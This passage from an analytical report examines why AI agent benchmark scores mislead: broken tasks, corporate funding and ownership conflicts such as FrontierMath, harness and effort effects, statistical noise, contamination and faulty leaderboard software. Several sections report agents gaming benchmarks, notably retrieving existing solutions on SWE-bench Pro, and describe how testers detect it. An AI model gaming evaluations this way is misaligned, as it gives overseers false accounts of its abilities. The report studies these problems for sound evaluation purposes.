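Counting partly correct reports raises the figures for Wang, Bianchi and colleagues to 81 and 91 percent. If between 73 and 91 percent of the major problems are real, the 25.7 percent rate would fall to roughly 19 to 23 percent. The auditor also missed some faults, so the true rate could be higher. The adjustment is rough because the 56 checked problems came from 12 well-known benchmarks and may not be typical of those in the other 156.

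The lists of known faults are incomplete, because people compiled most of them and missed some faults. An auditor can therefore appear to find a larger share of the faults than it really does. Buchanan and colleagues had a further problem, because they tested their auditor on 28 repairs that it had helped to choose.

The last test was fairer because reviewers examined all 34 tasks in a random sample, including those in which the automated auditor had found no faults. They confirmed 12 of its 14 reports and also found faults it had missed, such as a wrong reference answer in biology and a grader that gave inconsistent results. Automated audits are thus a good way to decide where experts should look first, but a clean report doesn't prove that a task works.

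Deleting every task that an AI auditor flags is also risky. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues did so, average scores rose by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But removing tasks that agents usually fail raises scores whether those tasks are broken or just hard, so repairing the tasks and running the agents again, as Buchanan and colleagues did, gives much better evidence.

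### Passes that nobody checks

Most of these audits started from failures. OpenAI chose the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed, and Zanoli and colleagues examined columns that the grader had rejected. The computer-use study included no recorded successes, and the paper acknowledges that it therefore can't estimate how often bad work passes.

Auditing only the failures can overstate an agent's score. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, and an audit of the 30 failures finds five that were good work. The corrected score is 75. But if seven of the 70 passes were bad work, the agent completed only 68 tasks, and the audit has moved the score further from the truth. A higher score after such an audit is therefore weak evidence that benchmarks generally underestimate agents.

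It is practical to begin an audit with the failures, because a strong agent has fewer failures than successes, and the failures include a high share of the broken tasks. False failures are also easier to notice, because people usually want to know why a capable agent failed an easy task but rarely investigate a success.

Reviewers who check whether incorrect solutions can pass a benchmark's tests have found that some do. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents could pass 5.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect code. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers reported low-coverage tests in 9.4 percent of tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review reported them in 4.1 percent, so automated audits may be especially poor at finding such tests.

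*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a similar problem in the tools a benchmark gives agents. In the telephone-company tasks of tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, a tool for adding mobile data didn't enforce one of its conditions. The researchers constructed 1,120 runs to exploit this flaw. All passed, and all failed after a small repair to the tool. As with the budget replies, this doesn't show how often agents exploit the flaw on their own.

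A better audit would have experts check random samples of both passes and failures. If *s* is the reported score, *a* the share of passes that are bad work and *f* the share of failures that are good work, the corrected score is

*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

Zanoli and colleagues had their engineers judge 15 columns that the grader had accepted, without showing them its verdict. The engineers agreed with the grader on all 15, but with such a small sample, up to 18 percent of accepted columns could still be wrong.

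## Companies as contributors, owners and customers

OpenAI could audit 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro because Scale AI had published them, but outsiders can't audit the tasks that Scale AI took from the private code of 18 start-ups. How far anyone can check a benchmark depends on the companies that supply its material and own the result. Some of these companies also earn money from the developers whose models they test.

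### The parts a company can play

Benchmark makers like to say that they worked "with industry". The phrase can cover very different kinds of involvement.

| What the company does | What this adds to trust | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies files or finished work | Evidence that somebody needed the task done | The company chooses what to release and may forbid publication |
| Lends staff to write or review tasks | Up-to-date knowledge of the job | One firm's habits become the standard; an AI developer's staff may learn private answers |
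| Advises on which work matters | A check on the choice of tasks | Its name may suggest more checking than it did |
| Pays for or owns the benchmark | Money for experts and repairs | It may see the answers or control what is published |
| Sells services to the developers tested | A ready supply of experts | It may favour customers or profit from low scores |
| Uses the results to choose an agent | A strong reason to want accurate scores | It may keep its own findings secret |

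Companies that buy AI agents have the most useful incentive, because they need scores to be accurate. A law firm that trusts an inflated score will get bad memos from the agent it chose. But the firm has little reason to share what it learns with competing firms.

One company can have several roles in a benchmark. Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models, helped to fund Agents' Last Exam (ALE), and two of its employees, including co-founder Vincent Sunn Chen, are on the benchmark's organising team. Sun and colleagues disclose both facts. Neither fact makes the mould-simulation task less realistic, but to judge whether the benchmark favours anyone, a reader would also need to know which of the tested developers are Snorkel's customers.

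### Former employers and actual partners

Patwardhan and colleagues name 59 of the former employers of GDPval's experts, including Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the US Department of Justice. The list doesn't show that any of them supplied files, approved tasks or knew about the project. Google is also listed, but that doesn't mean it helped OpenAI test Gemini 2.5 Pro against OpenAI's own models.

The companies that did take part are harder to identify, because Patwardhan and colleagues thank their "vendor partners" without naming them. If one of those vendors recruited or managed the experts, it had far more influence on the tasks than any of their former employers.

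ALE lists its contributors' current affiliations, which include JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and AstraZeneca. This is a closer connection, but a bank's analyst can write a task from general knowledge of the job without the bank contributing anything. Sun and colleagues describe the advisory committee as a group of industry professionals and practitioners, but only two of its 15 members are affiliated with companies: Yamini Rangan of HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, and Bradley Rothenberg of nTop, which makes engineering software. Their membership doesn't mean that either company supplied customer data.

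Some manufacturers seem to have contributed directly to ALE. In the talk published by Snorkel AI, ALE's makers say they worked with manufacturers and got real workflows and data from them. They don't name the manufacturers, perhaps for good commercial reasons, so outsiders can't ask those companies whether the tasks match what happens in their factories.

Affiliations also matter when a contributor works for a company under test. ALE's contributors include employees of Google, whose models are on the leaderboard, and someone from the OpenClaw Foundation, which shares its name with one of the tested harnesses. Anyone who writes a private task knows its answer. One or two such tasks among 1,490 would barely move a score, and there is no sign that anyone has misused them, but the makers could easily record who wrote each task and leave it out when they test products from that person's employer.

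In Mercor's announcement, *Introducing APEX-Agents*, Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) name two partners. The file-storage company Box helped Mercor define what a real company's file system looks like. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, gave early feedback on the design, scope and realism of the law projects. They also say Harvey confirmed the tasks' complexity and value.

Anyone can easily assess Box's advice by looking through the folders of files that Mercor published. Harvey's endorsement is harder to assess because the announcement omits how many tasks Harvey examined, the qualifications of the people who examined them, and how many tasks they found inadequate. Harvey also has a commercial interest in how people judge AI's legal work. Its feedback may well have improved the law projects, but as evidence, its endorsement is closer to a testimonial than to the reviews that other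 benchmark makers document.

Mercor's promotional pages describe outside involvement in more impressive terms than the research paper does. *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* calls the benchmark a collaboration with Box and Harvey, but the paper's acknowledgements mention neither company. The same page refers to practising professionals from firms such as McKinsey, whereas Vidgen and colleagues describe former McKinsey consultants. *Introducing the APEX-agents benchmark* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025), an announcement, has a placeholder for a third partner alongside Box and Harvey. It is only a draft, but it suggests that a partner could join when much of the work was already done.

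### Why companies rarely release their files

When a bank values a company that its client hopes to buy, its spreadsheet might contain the client's secret offer price, the salaries of people who may lose their jobs, and formulas that reveal the bank's own valuation method. Publishing the file would break the bank's promise of confidentiality to its client, expose personal data and give away a trade secret. The bank could give up its own secret, but it can't consent on behalf of the client or the employees.

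Companies may also worry that their files would embarrass them, since ordinary files contain mistakes, blunt remarks and abandoned plans. But including this material would make a benchmark more realistic.

Benchmark makers have several substitutes, each with a cost in realism or in outside scrutiny.

A benchmark maker can start with real work files and remove or replace the sensitive details. For GDPval's public tasks, OpenAI removed information that could identify the task authors and replaced the names of private individuals with fictitious ones. Outsiders can inspect the scrubbed files but can't compare them with the originals, so they can't tell whether scrubbing made a task easier. For example, if a payment went to the wrong customer because two customers had nearly identical names, renaming them "Customer A" and "Customer B" would remove the source of the error.

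**Invented companies and records.** Because no real client's secrets are involved, the maker can publish everything, as Mercor did with APEX-Agents.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, shows how detailed such inventions can be. Tax experts developed its 50 assignments and 1,789 files from situations in their profession. In one assignment, a company that services industrial silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' movements shows work in five states, which affects where it owes tax. Another includes a photograph of a handwritten receipt that the agent must reconcile with spending records.

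These are good tests of whether an agent investigates instead of accepting what the client says. But the clue is in the log because an author put it there. A real client might have lost the log or kept three versions with different errors, and the files might contain a dozen oddities unrelated to tax. Invented records include such clutter only if the author thinks of it.

Some ALE tasks draw on published papers, datasets and technical standards. Anyone can check these sources, but an organisation usually tidies a document before publishing it. The material may also have been in a model's training data.

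SWE-bench Pro includes private start-up code that preserves the awkward details of commercial software, and models are less likely to have trained on it. However, outsiders must trust Scale AI's description of these tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken. The rate among the start-up tasks could be higher or lower, and only people with access to them can find out.

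Epoch AI tested agents on real assignments from its own staff's work and did not need to release its internal files. Mercor (2026) sells businesses a platform that is meant to turn their way of working into instructions for agents and then continuously measure the agents' output. Testing inside a company can preserve almost all of the realism, but other companies can't repeat the test. A supplier that both improves the agents and measures their improvement also has an interest in finding that they improved.

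A company that keeps its benchmark tasks private could restore some scrutiny by letting an outside auditor examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would publish the share of faulty tasks and the kinds of fault, but not the task files. Readers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company that owns the benchmark.

### Developers that write their own tests

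OpenAI wrote GDPval, paid its experts and tested its own models on it. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came ahead of GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through Anthropic's website so that it could use a new feature for creating files. A company determined to flatter its own model would be unlikely to do this, so the result is good evidence against crude favouritism.

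A competitor's lead on GDPval is weaker evidence against other kinds of bias. Every large AI developer benefits if customers and investors believe that AI is close to expert quality, and that belief depends more on how high the scores are than on which company comes first. GDPval's narrow scope and full instructions probably raise every model's score, so OpenAI could gain from them even with a competitor in the lead.

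There is no evidence that OpenAI chose these features for commercial reasons, and they make a benchmark much easier to run. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the features and published the experiment with shortened prompts, which a company interested only in promotion could have left out.

A competitor's poor result doesn't show whether a benchmark is biased either. GPT-6 Astra came last in Google DeepMind's benchmark of visual work, which could mean that the tasks suit Google's models or that GPT-6 Astra is bad at reading blueprints. Independent researchers could help settle the question by writing new tasks to the same specification and checking whether the models' ranking changes.

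OpenAI's control of GDPval also gives it an advantage, even if the company doesn't try to exploit it. Its staff can study the 1,100 unpublished tasks, while other developers can't. The published scores avoid this problem because they come from the 220 public tasks. If OpenAI reported scores on the private tasks, readers would need to know whether anyone who trains or tunes its models had seen them.

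Owners can also decide how to present results. Vidgen and colleagues originally ranked agents on APEX-Agents by the chance of meeting every criterion, but Mercor's benchmark page now uses the mean share of criteria met as the main measure. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* puts Gemini 4 Argon first with 82.4 percent, which is probably a mean share. If so, it should be compared with the 39.5 percent that the original leader, Gemini 3 Flash, got on the same measure, rather than with its better-known score of 24.0 percent on the original measure. Progress has been rapid on either comparison, but a reader who missed the change of measure would overstate it.

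### Companies that sell expert data

AI laboratories buy a great deal of expert labour. *Mercor*, Kim's report for the investment firm Contrary, describes demand for thousands of specialists to evaluate models' answers, record which ones they prefer and build environments for training models. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Snorkel AI sell to this market, and all four have published or helped to make benchmarks.

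These companies have an advantage because, through their business, they already know many accountants and lawyers, have ways of checking those people's work, and see where models fail. An academic group would struggle to assemble 256 experts, as Mercor did for APEX-Agents.

It also creates at least three conflicts of interest. First, low scores are good advertising for a company that sells the expertise models lack. Foody and colleagues announced that frontier models completed less than 25 percent of APEX-Agents tasks and that none was ready to replace a professional. On Surge AI's tax benchmark, the best model passes 10.8 percent of the time, but Surge AI set the passing threshold at 95 percent of the criteria.

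A strict threshold may be right for tax returns, where one serious error can spoil the whole document. Low scores are also common on new benchmarks made by people with nothing to sell, and scores on Mercor's APEX-Agents have not stayed low. Still, a company's incentive to make models look bad is a good reason to ask for results at several thresholds, so that readers can see how much of the failure depends on the threshold the company chose.

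Second, a seller may want a large customer to do well. This incentive would have the opposite effect, raising one developer's score relative to the others. The seller could help that customer without altering any marks, by giving it more time to fix technical problems or testing its newest model first. Scale AI also has a model developer as a part owner, since Meta bought a 49 percent stake in it in 2025.

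The third conflict is probably the most serious, and it can arise even if everyone is honest. A company may sell training tasks written by the same experts, from the same templates and with the same style of rubric as its benchmark. The customer's model then learns what those experts tend to ask and reward, even though it never sees a test task. Testing and training clearly overlap in APEX-Agents. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the mean share of criteria met can be more useful for training than the pass rate, because it rewards partial progress. They also describe the software that runs the benchmark as infrastructure for reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn from repeated attempts.

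Researchers could look for this effect by comparing results on the seller's benchmark with results on a similar one from an unconnected group. Suppose models from developers who buy the seller's legal training data gain 15 points on its legal benchmark but only 4 on the other, while models from developers who buy nothing from it gain 8 on both. The customers' models would then probably have learned the seller's habits as well as some law. Researchers need to know who the customers are to make this comparison.

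The sellers' main safeguard is to publish their benchmarks. Mercor released all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their files, rubrics and reference outputs, along with the software that runs them. Surge AI put its tax dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Anyone can look for unfair tasks or repeat a test. This is a good defence against biased grading, but it also lets every developer download the answers and train on them.

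ALE takes the opposite approach to that problem, keeping most tasks private and planning to rotate them every six months. But in the talk published by Snorkel AI, its makers also say they send AI laboratories the full records of agents' runs so that the laboratories can see why their models failed. A full record normally contains the task's instructions and much of what the agent found in the files. Sharing these records does little harm if the runs are on public tasks, as they are in the published results. Sharing records of runs on private tasks would give the laboratories much of the private set, and rotation would only limit how long the advantage lasted.

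### FrontierMath and OpenAI

The best-known dispute over a benchmark's ownership concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 percent. Fortune (2025) reports that earlier models had scored less than 2 percent. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of it.

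Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many of them didn't know. After a contractor complained publicly, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

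In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, Epoch's main reassurance is that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The discussion also mentions problems held back from OpenAI as an extra safeguard, but that safeguard wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on a set still in development.

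Even if it keeps a promise not to train on the problems, a developer that can see them can also adjust its harness to them or choose whichever version of a model does best on them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but competitors had no such opportunity, and outsiders had no way to rule it out.

Later tests with the held-back problems are fairly reassuring. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that on the benchmark's hardest tier, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (18 percent) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch held back (50 percent). If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, the model would probably have done better on those.

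Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a mixed result for a later model:

| Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide. In Tiers 1–3, the figures are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 5 points to an advantage of about 25 on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The Tier 1–3 comparison is also weaker than the Tier 4 one, because OpenAI had the questions for all of the Tier 1–3 problems and lacked only some of the solutions.

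The two groups may also differ in difficulty. Epoch could account for that by comparing OpenAI's models with those of developers who have no access. If everyone's models score 10 points higher on the first group, those problems are probably easier, but if only OpenAI's models do, access is the more likely explanation.

Corporate money also had benefits. Epoch says that building such a benchmark takes substantial resources, and OpenAI supplied them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, and Epoch lists a FrontierMath data audit among its paid work for OpenAI that year. The audit probably contributed to the new version. If so, OpenAI paid to make the benchmark more accurate, even though it had the most obvious conflict of interest.

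### What the makers should disclose

Each of these conflicts leads to a question that a reader can't answer from the tasks or the scores. Makers should therefore publish the following with every set of results:

- *Funding.* Who paid for the tasks, the reviews and the test runs, including any free use of models?
- *Ownership and control.* Who owns the tasks, and who can change the scoring, delay publication or refuse to test a model?
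- *Access to the private set.* Who has seen the instructions, the reference outputs, the rubrics or the records of agents' runs, and since when?
- *Sales to the developers tested.* Which of them bought services from the maker or its funders, and did the purchases include training data from the benchmark's authors?
- *The role of each named company.* Did it supply files, review tasks, give advice or merely once employ an author?

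The mathematicians' complaint about FrontierMath also shows why contributors should get this information before they start, because some might be willing to write problems for a public test but refuse to write them for one developer.

Epoch AI now discloses much about its funding and about who has access to its FrontierMath benchmark. The benchmark's page states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists clients by year and project, including work for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though it may omit engagements under $30,000. Because these two competing developers both pay Epoch, it is less likely to favour either one, but they still share an interest in how people see AI's progress.

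If a company that sells data is forbidden by contract to name its customers, it could still state how many of the tested developers are customers and what kind of data they buy. For example, it could report that five of the eight developers on its leaderboard had bought training tasks in the profession the benchmark covers during the past year. If the contracts allow it, the company could also give the average score of the five customers and of the other three developers, so readers could see whether customers tend to do better without learning who they are.

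## Checking a reported score

A score can mislead even when the benchmark has fair tasks, an accurate grader and an owner with nothing to gain. The score may depend on an unusual set-up or a lucky run. The model may have seen the answers, or the software that records the results may be faulty.

### Which agent earned the score

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the model and the harness each contribute to a score. It ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits every guest at a dinner. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. One model didn't run in one of the harnesses, which left 59 pairings and 53,100 graded runs.

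The models' pass rates, averaged over harnesses, ranged from 18.8 to 62.5 percent, while the harnesses' pass rates, averaged over models, ranged only from 42.9 to 45.2 percent. The choice of model accounted for 95.7 percent of the variation between pairings of model and harness, and the choice of harness for 0.4 percent.

These shares depend on including some very weak models. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation and the harness for 16.5 percent. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 9.9 points, while only 1.1 points separated the top three models, so the harness can change which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra scored 4.3 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but 7.6 points lower in Claude Code.

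The restaurant task shows that a harness can affect the score without affecting the main result. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the answer didn't name all the files that supported the choice. With the model GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for this reason, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

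The lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and OpenClaw had the highest average of the five harnesses. It led Pi by only a hundredth of a point, which is too little to recommend it over Pi. When the researchers left out the criteria about naming sources and spotting outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on Agents' Last Exam (ALE). Pass rates varied by 16.8 points across models run in the same harness. When only the harness changed, the rate varied by 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7. They conclude that the choice of model produces roughly three times as much spread as the choice of harness.

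That comparison leaves out the largest harness effect in ALE's own results. GPT-5.4 passed 20.5 percent of the tasks in OpenClaw, 11.8 percent in a simplified version called ALE-Claw, and 7.2 percent in Codex, the model developer's own harness. This 13-point range is nearly as wide as the range across models. GPT-5.4 may work poorly in some harnesses, but a gap this large could also come from faulty runs.

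ARC-AGI-3 provides a more extreme example, though not from professional work. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent for the same model in two different harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

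| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large at the same setting. Both figures are valid. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter better shows what GPT-6 Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it.

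Effort settings also affect scores on everyday tasks. In ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8 percent of tasks at its lowest setting and 48.9 percent at its highest, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4.1 points lower at its highest setting than at its lowest.

A score can partly reflect a second model's work. When a model refuses a task on safety grounds, some agents switch to another model, often a less capable one. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* counts a finished attempt of this kind like any other. Anyone who reports a score should therefore state the model version, effort setting, harness, time limit and treatment of refusals, because nobody can repeat the test without them.

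### How much of a lead is luck

An agent would get a somewhat different score on another sample of equally good tasks. The *standard error* measures how much the score would typically vary. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

In ALE's first results, from June 2026, GPT-5.5 in Codex did best, passing 24 percent of 152 tasks. The standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 152), or about 3.5 points. Two standard errors either way gives a range of 17 to 31 percent, a reasonable estimate of the agent's pass rate on tasks of this kind.

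Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code came third with 22 percent. If each agent had attempted its own sample of 152 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.8 points. The scores of two equally good agents would then differ by 2 points or more about two-thirds of the time. A 2-point lead would be statistically significant only if each agent attempted about 3,400 tasks.

Because both agents attempted the same tasks, they can be compared with a more sensitive test, a *paired comparison*, which counts only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. A lead of 2 points on 152 tasks is a lead of three tasks. If the first agent alone passed 13 tasks and the second alone passed 10, that difference could easily arise by chance. The best case for the first agent is that it alone passed three tasks and the second alone passed none. But even if the agents were equally good and differed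 on three tasks, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time. So a single run on 152 tasks cannot make a 2-point lead convincing.

Larger differences can pass this kind of test. To estimate the uncertainty in ShellBench results, Koc and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from its tasks and compared Gemini 4 Carbon with GPT-6 Astra on each sample. Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety criterion in 11.1 percentage points more of its runs, with a 95 percent interval of 6.4 to 16.1 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

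An agent may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In ShellBench, this variation gave a pairing's overall score a standard deviation of about 2 points. Averaging several runs reduces this part of the error but not the part that comes from having only 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra attempted every task 45 times across the harnesses and settings, but we still can't tell whether it would keep its lead of about a point on 100 new tasks.

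Because an agent's score varies from run to run, a developer can also inflate it by publishing only the best result. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points too high on average.

The standard error formula overstates a benchmark's precision when tasks have something in common. In APEX-Agents, for example, each simulated project has about 14.5 tasks on average. If an agent's results within a project have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because it misreads the same spreadsheet each time, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 13.5 × 0.1, or 2.35. The benchmark's 480 tasks then provide about as much information as 204 independent ones.

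### Passing every time

An average pass rate doesn't show whether an agent is reliable, so some benchmark makers report *pass^k* (read "pass to the power k"), the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all *k* tries. It is easy to confuse with *pass@k*, the share on which the agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries.

Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose one agent has a 75 percent chance of success on every task. A second agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds half of the time on the rest, so it also averages 75 percent.

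| Tries (*k*) | Agent with a 75% chance on every task | Agent that is perfect on half of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 56% | 63% |
| 4 | 32% | 53% |
| 8 | 10% | 50% |

Someone has to check all of the first agent's work, so the second agent is much more useful to anyone who can work out which half of the tasks it is good at.

Real agents seem to lie between these extremes. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 percent of individual attempts in ShellBench. If it had the same chance of passing every task, it would pass all three attempts on 24 percent of tasks and at least one on 95 percent. The actual figures were 48.8 and 75.1 percent, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks.

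Measuring reliability can also change a ranking. On the *Dev Set Leaderboard* of CAR-bench, a benchmark whose tasks include ambiguous requests, GPT-5.2 averages 68 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 67 percent. On pass^3, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all three trials, Claude Opus 4.6 leads by 58 to 53 percent.

Even a very high pass rate drops when an agent has to succeed repeatedly. An agent with a 97 percent chance of passing each try, independent of the others, would pass five out of five tries on about 86 percent of tasks.

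The main drawback of pass^k is that it requires many runs, at least eight of every task for pass^8. The score also depends on the grader, because one that gives different verdicts on the same work can make a consistent agent look unreliable. Koc and colleagues resubmitted 40 unchanged pieces of work to their model judge several times, and six received both a pass and a fail.

### Contamination and gaming

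Testers look for gaming in the full record of an agent's actions, which usually shows it. A model that learned the answer in training can simply write it down, so testers look for this contamination mainly in the scores.

The usual test for contamination compares a model's scores on public and private tasks, as Epoch AI did with the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could see and those that Epoch held back. Some benchmark makers also put a *canary* in their files, a unique string that developers can use to keep the files out of training data. A model that can reproduce the canary was almost certainly trained on text containing it, but a model that can't may still have been trained on copies of the tasks that lacked it.

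Only about 10 percent of ALE's tasks are public, so a model's scores on public and private tasks can be compared. Sun and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the full pool as well as on the public tasks. It did well in largely the same fields on both (a correlation of 0.89), but its pass rate was higher on the full pool because the private tasks are easier on average. This makes contamination harder to spot, because a contaminated model might gain just enough on the public tasks to match its score on the easier private ones. A better test would compare the gap between a model's public and private scores with the same gap for a model released before the public tasks were available.

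Keeping tasks private doesn't fully protect them. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testing one sends the task instructions to its developer, and the benchmark's makers have to trust the developer not to use them. Rotating the tasks, as ALE's makers plan to do, limits how long a leak can raise scores.

After a rotation, new scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. ALE's published pass rates come from three versions of the public set. The latest rates are in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

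| Agent | June 2026 (152 tasks) | Archived leaderboard (147 tasks) | Version 1.1 (122 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | – | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | – | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro in Kimi Code | – | – | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw | – | – | 45.9% |

The top score has nearly doubled since June, but some of the rise comes from changes to the tasks. Two agents appear on both Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard and the new one. Their scores rose by 8.4 and 5.2 points with the same model and harness, so the tasks in version 1.1 are probably easier or less faulty. The remaining improvement is large. On the archived leaderboard, whose tasks were probably much closer to June's, Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 14 points above June's best result.

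Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is much less certain than the progress since June. It passed 56 of the 122 tasks, three more than Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5. That gap is about 2.5 percentage points, and the standard error is about 4.5. Gemini 4 Carbon also ran in ALE-Claw, while the agents just behind it used their own developers' harnesses.

A reader can easily pick up the wrong number for these agents. Gemini 4 Carbon's 77.4 percent is a mean score that includes partial credit. A panel on Snorkel AI's page gives the best pass rate for Codex as 25 percent, but the table on the same page gives 42.6 percent. The panel seems to be left over from the earlier results. Snorkel AI says private tasks decide ALE's official leaderboard, but the version 1.1 figures come from public tasks, so the private set doesn't protect them.

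Artificial Analysis checks for gaming in two ways. On FrontierCode-AA, a set of 132 unpublished programming tasks, a program first scans the record of each attempt for signs that the agent obtained an existing solution. Clear cases score zero, and a model judge examines doubtful ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a model judge reads the full record of every passing attempt, along with the task, its tests and its reference solution. An agent may use the internet to install software or read documentation. It still gets credit if it looked for the answer, found nothing and then solved the task itself.

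Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts that passed but then lost credit because of gaming. These rates aren't comparable between the two benchmarks because the checks differ. The method also needs complete records, so outsiders can't apply it to a score that a developer publishes without them.

Datacurve, a company that makes programming benchmarks, examined agents' runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that in some passing runs the agent had retrieved the existing solution instead of writing one, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve had an interest in the finding because it was promoting its own replacement, DeepSWE. But the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) recorded the same behaviour in its own runs. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes changing the test environment to remove access to existing solutions, and warns that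 more capable models may find other ways to get them.

Artificial Analysis removed its version of SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 and added DeepSWE. It recorded the change without giving a reason. Gaming and contamination are likely reasons, since Datacurve wrote new tasks for DeepSWE to reduce both, as its engineer James Shi explained in a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference organiser. OpenAI estimated in an audit that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, but it published the audit in July, so the audit can't have prompted the change unless Artificial Analysis knew of it in advance.

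In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in its index. Terminal-Bench, another part of the index, went through several versions in 2026. Index scores from May and November therefore come from largely different tests, and the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

### Faults in the measuring software

The software that turns an agent's run into a leaderboard entry determines when to grade the run, adds up the cost, stores the record and sometimes regrades old runs. A fault in any of these steps can produce a wrong but believable number. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked two carefully maintained leaderboards by recalculating their results from published records, without running any agent. They were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), created partly to make agent evaluation more consistent, and the leaderboard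 for tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

| What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|
| HAL's software counted the cost of some model calls twice | The cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46 |
| HAL recorded ungraded runs as failures | One harness appeared 13 points worse than another when they were about equal |
| HAL stored the grader's actions as the agent's | 68% of 2,334 records of airline tasks contain actions the agent never took |
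| Tau2-bench's newer software misread four old files | Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message |

The second fault led to the most misleading conclusion, that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work. HAL ran nine models on tau-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. The general harness scored 30 percent on the tasks that involve the airline's database, 13 points behind the other, so a reader could reasonably draw that conclusion.

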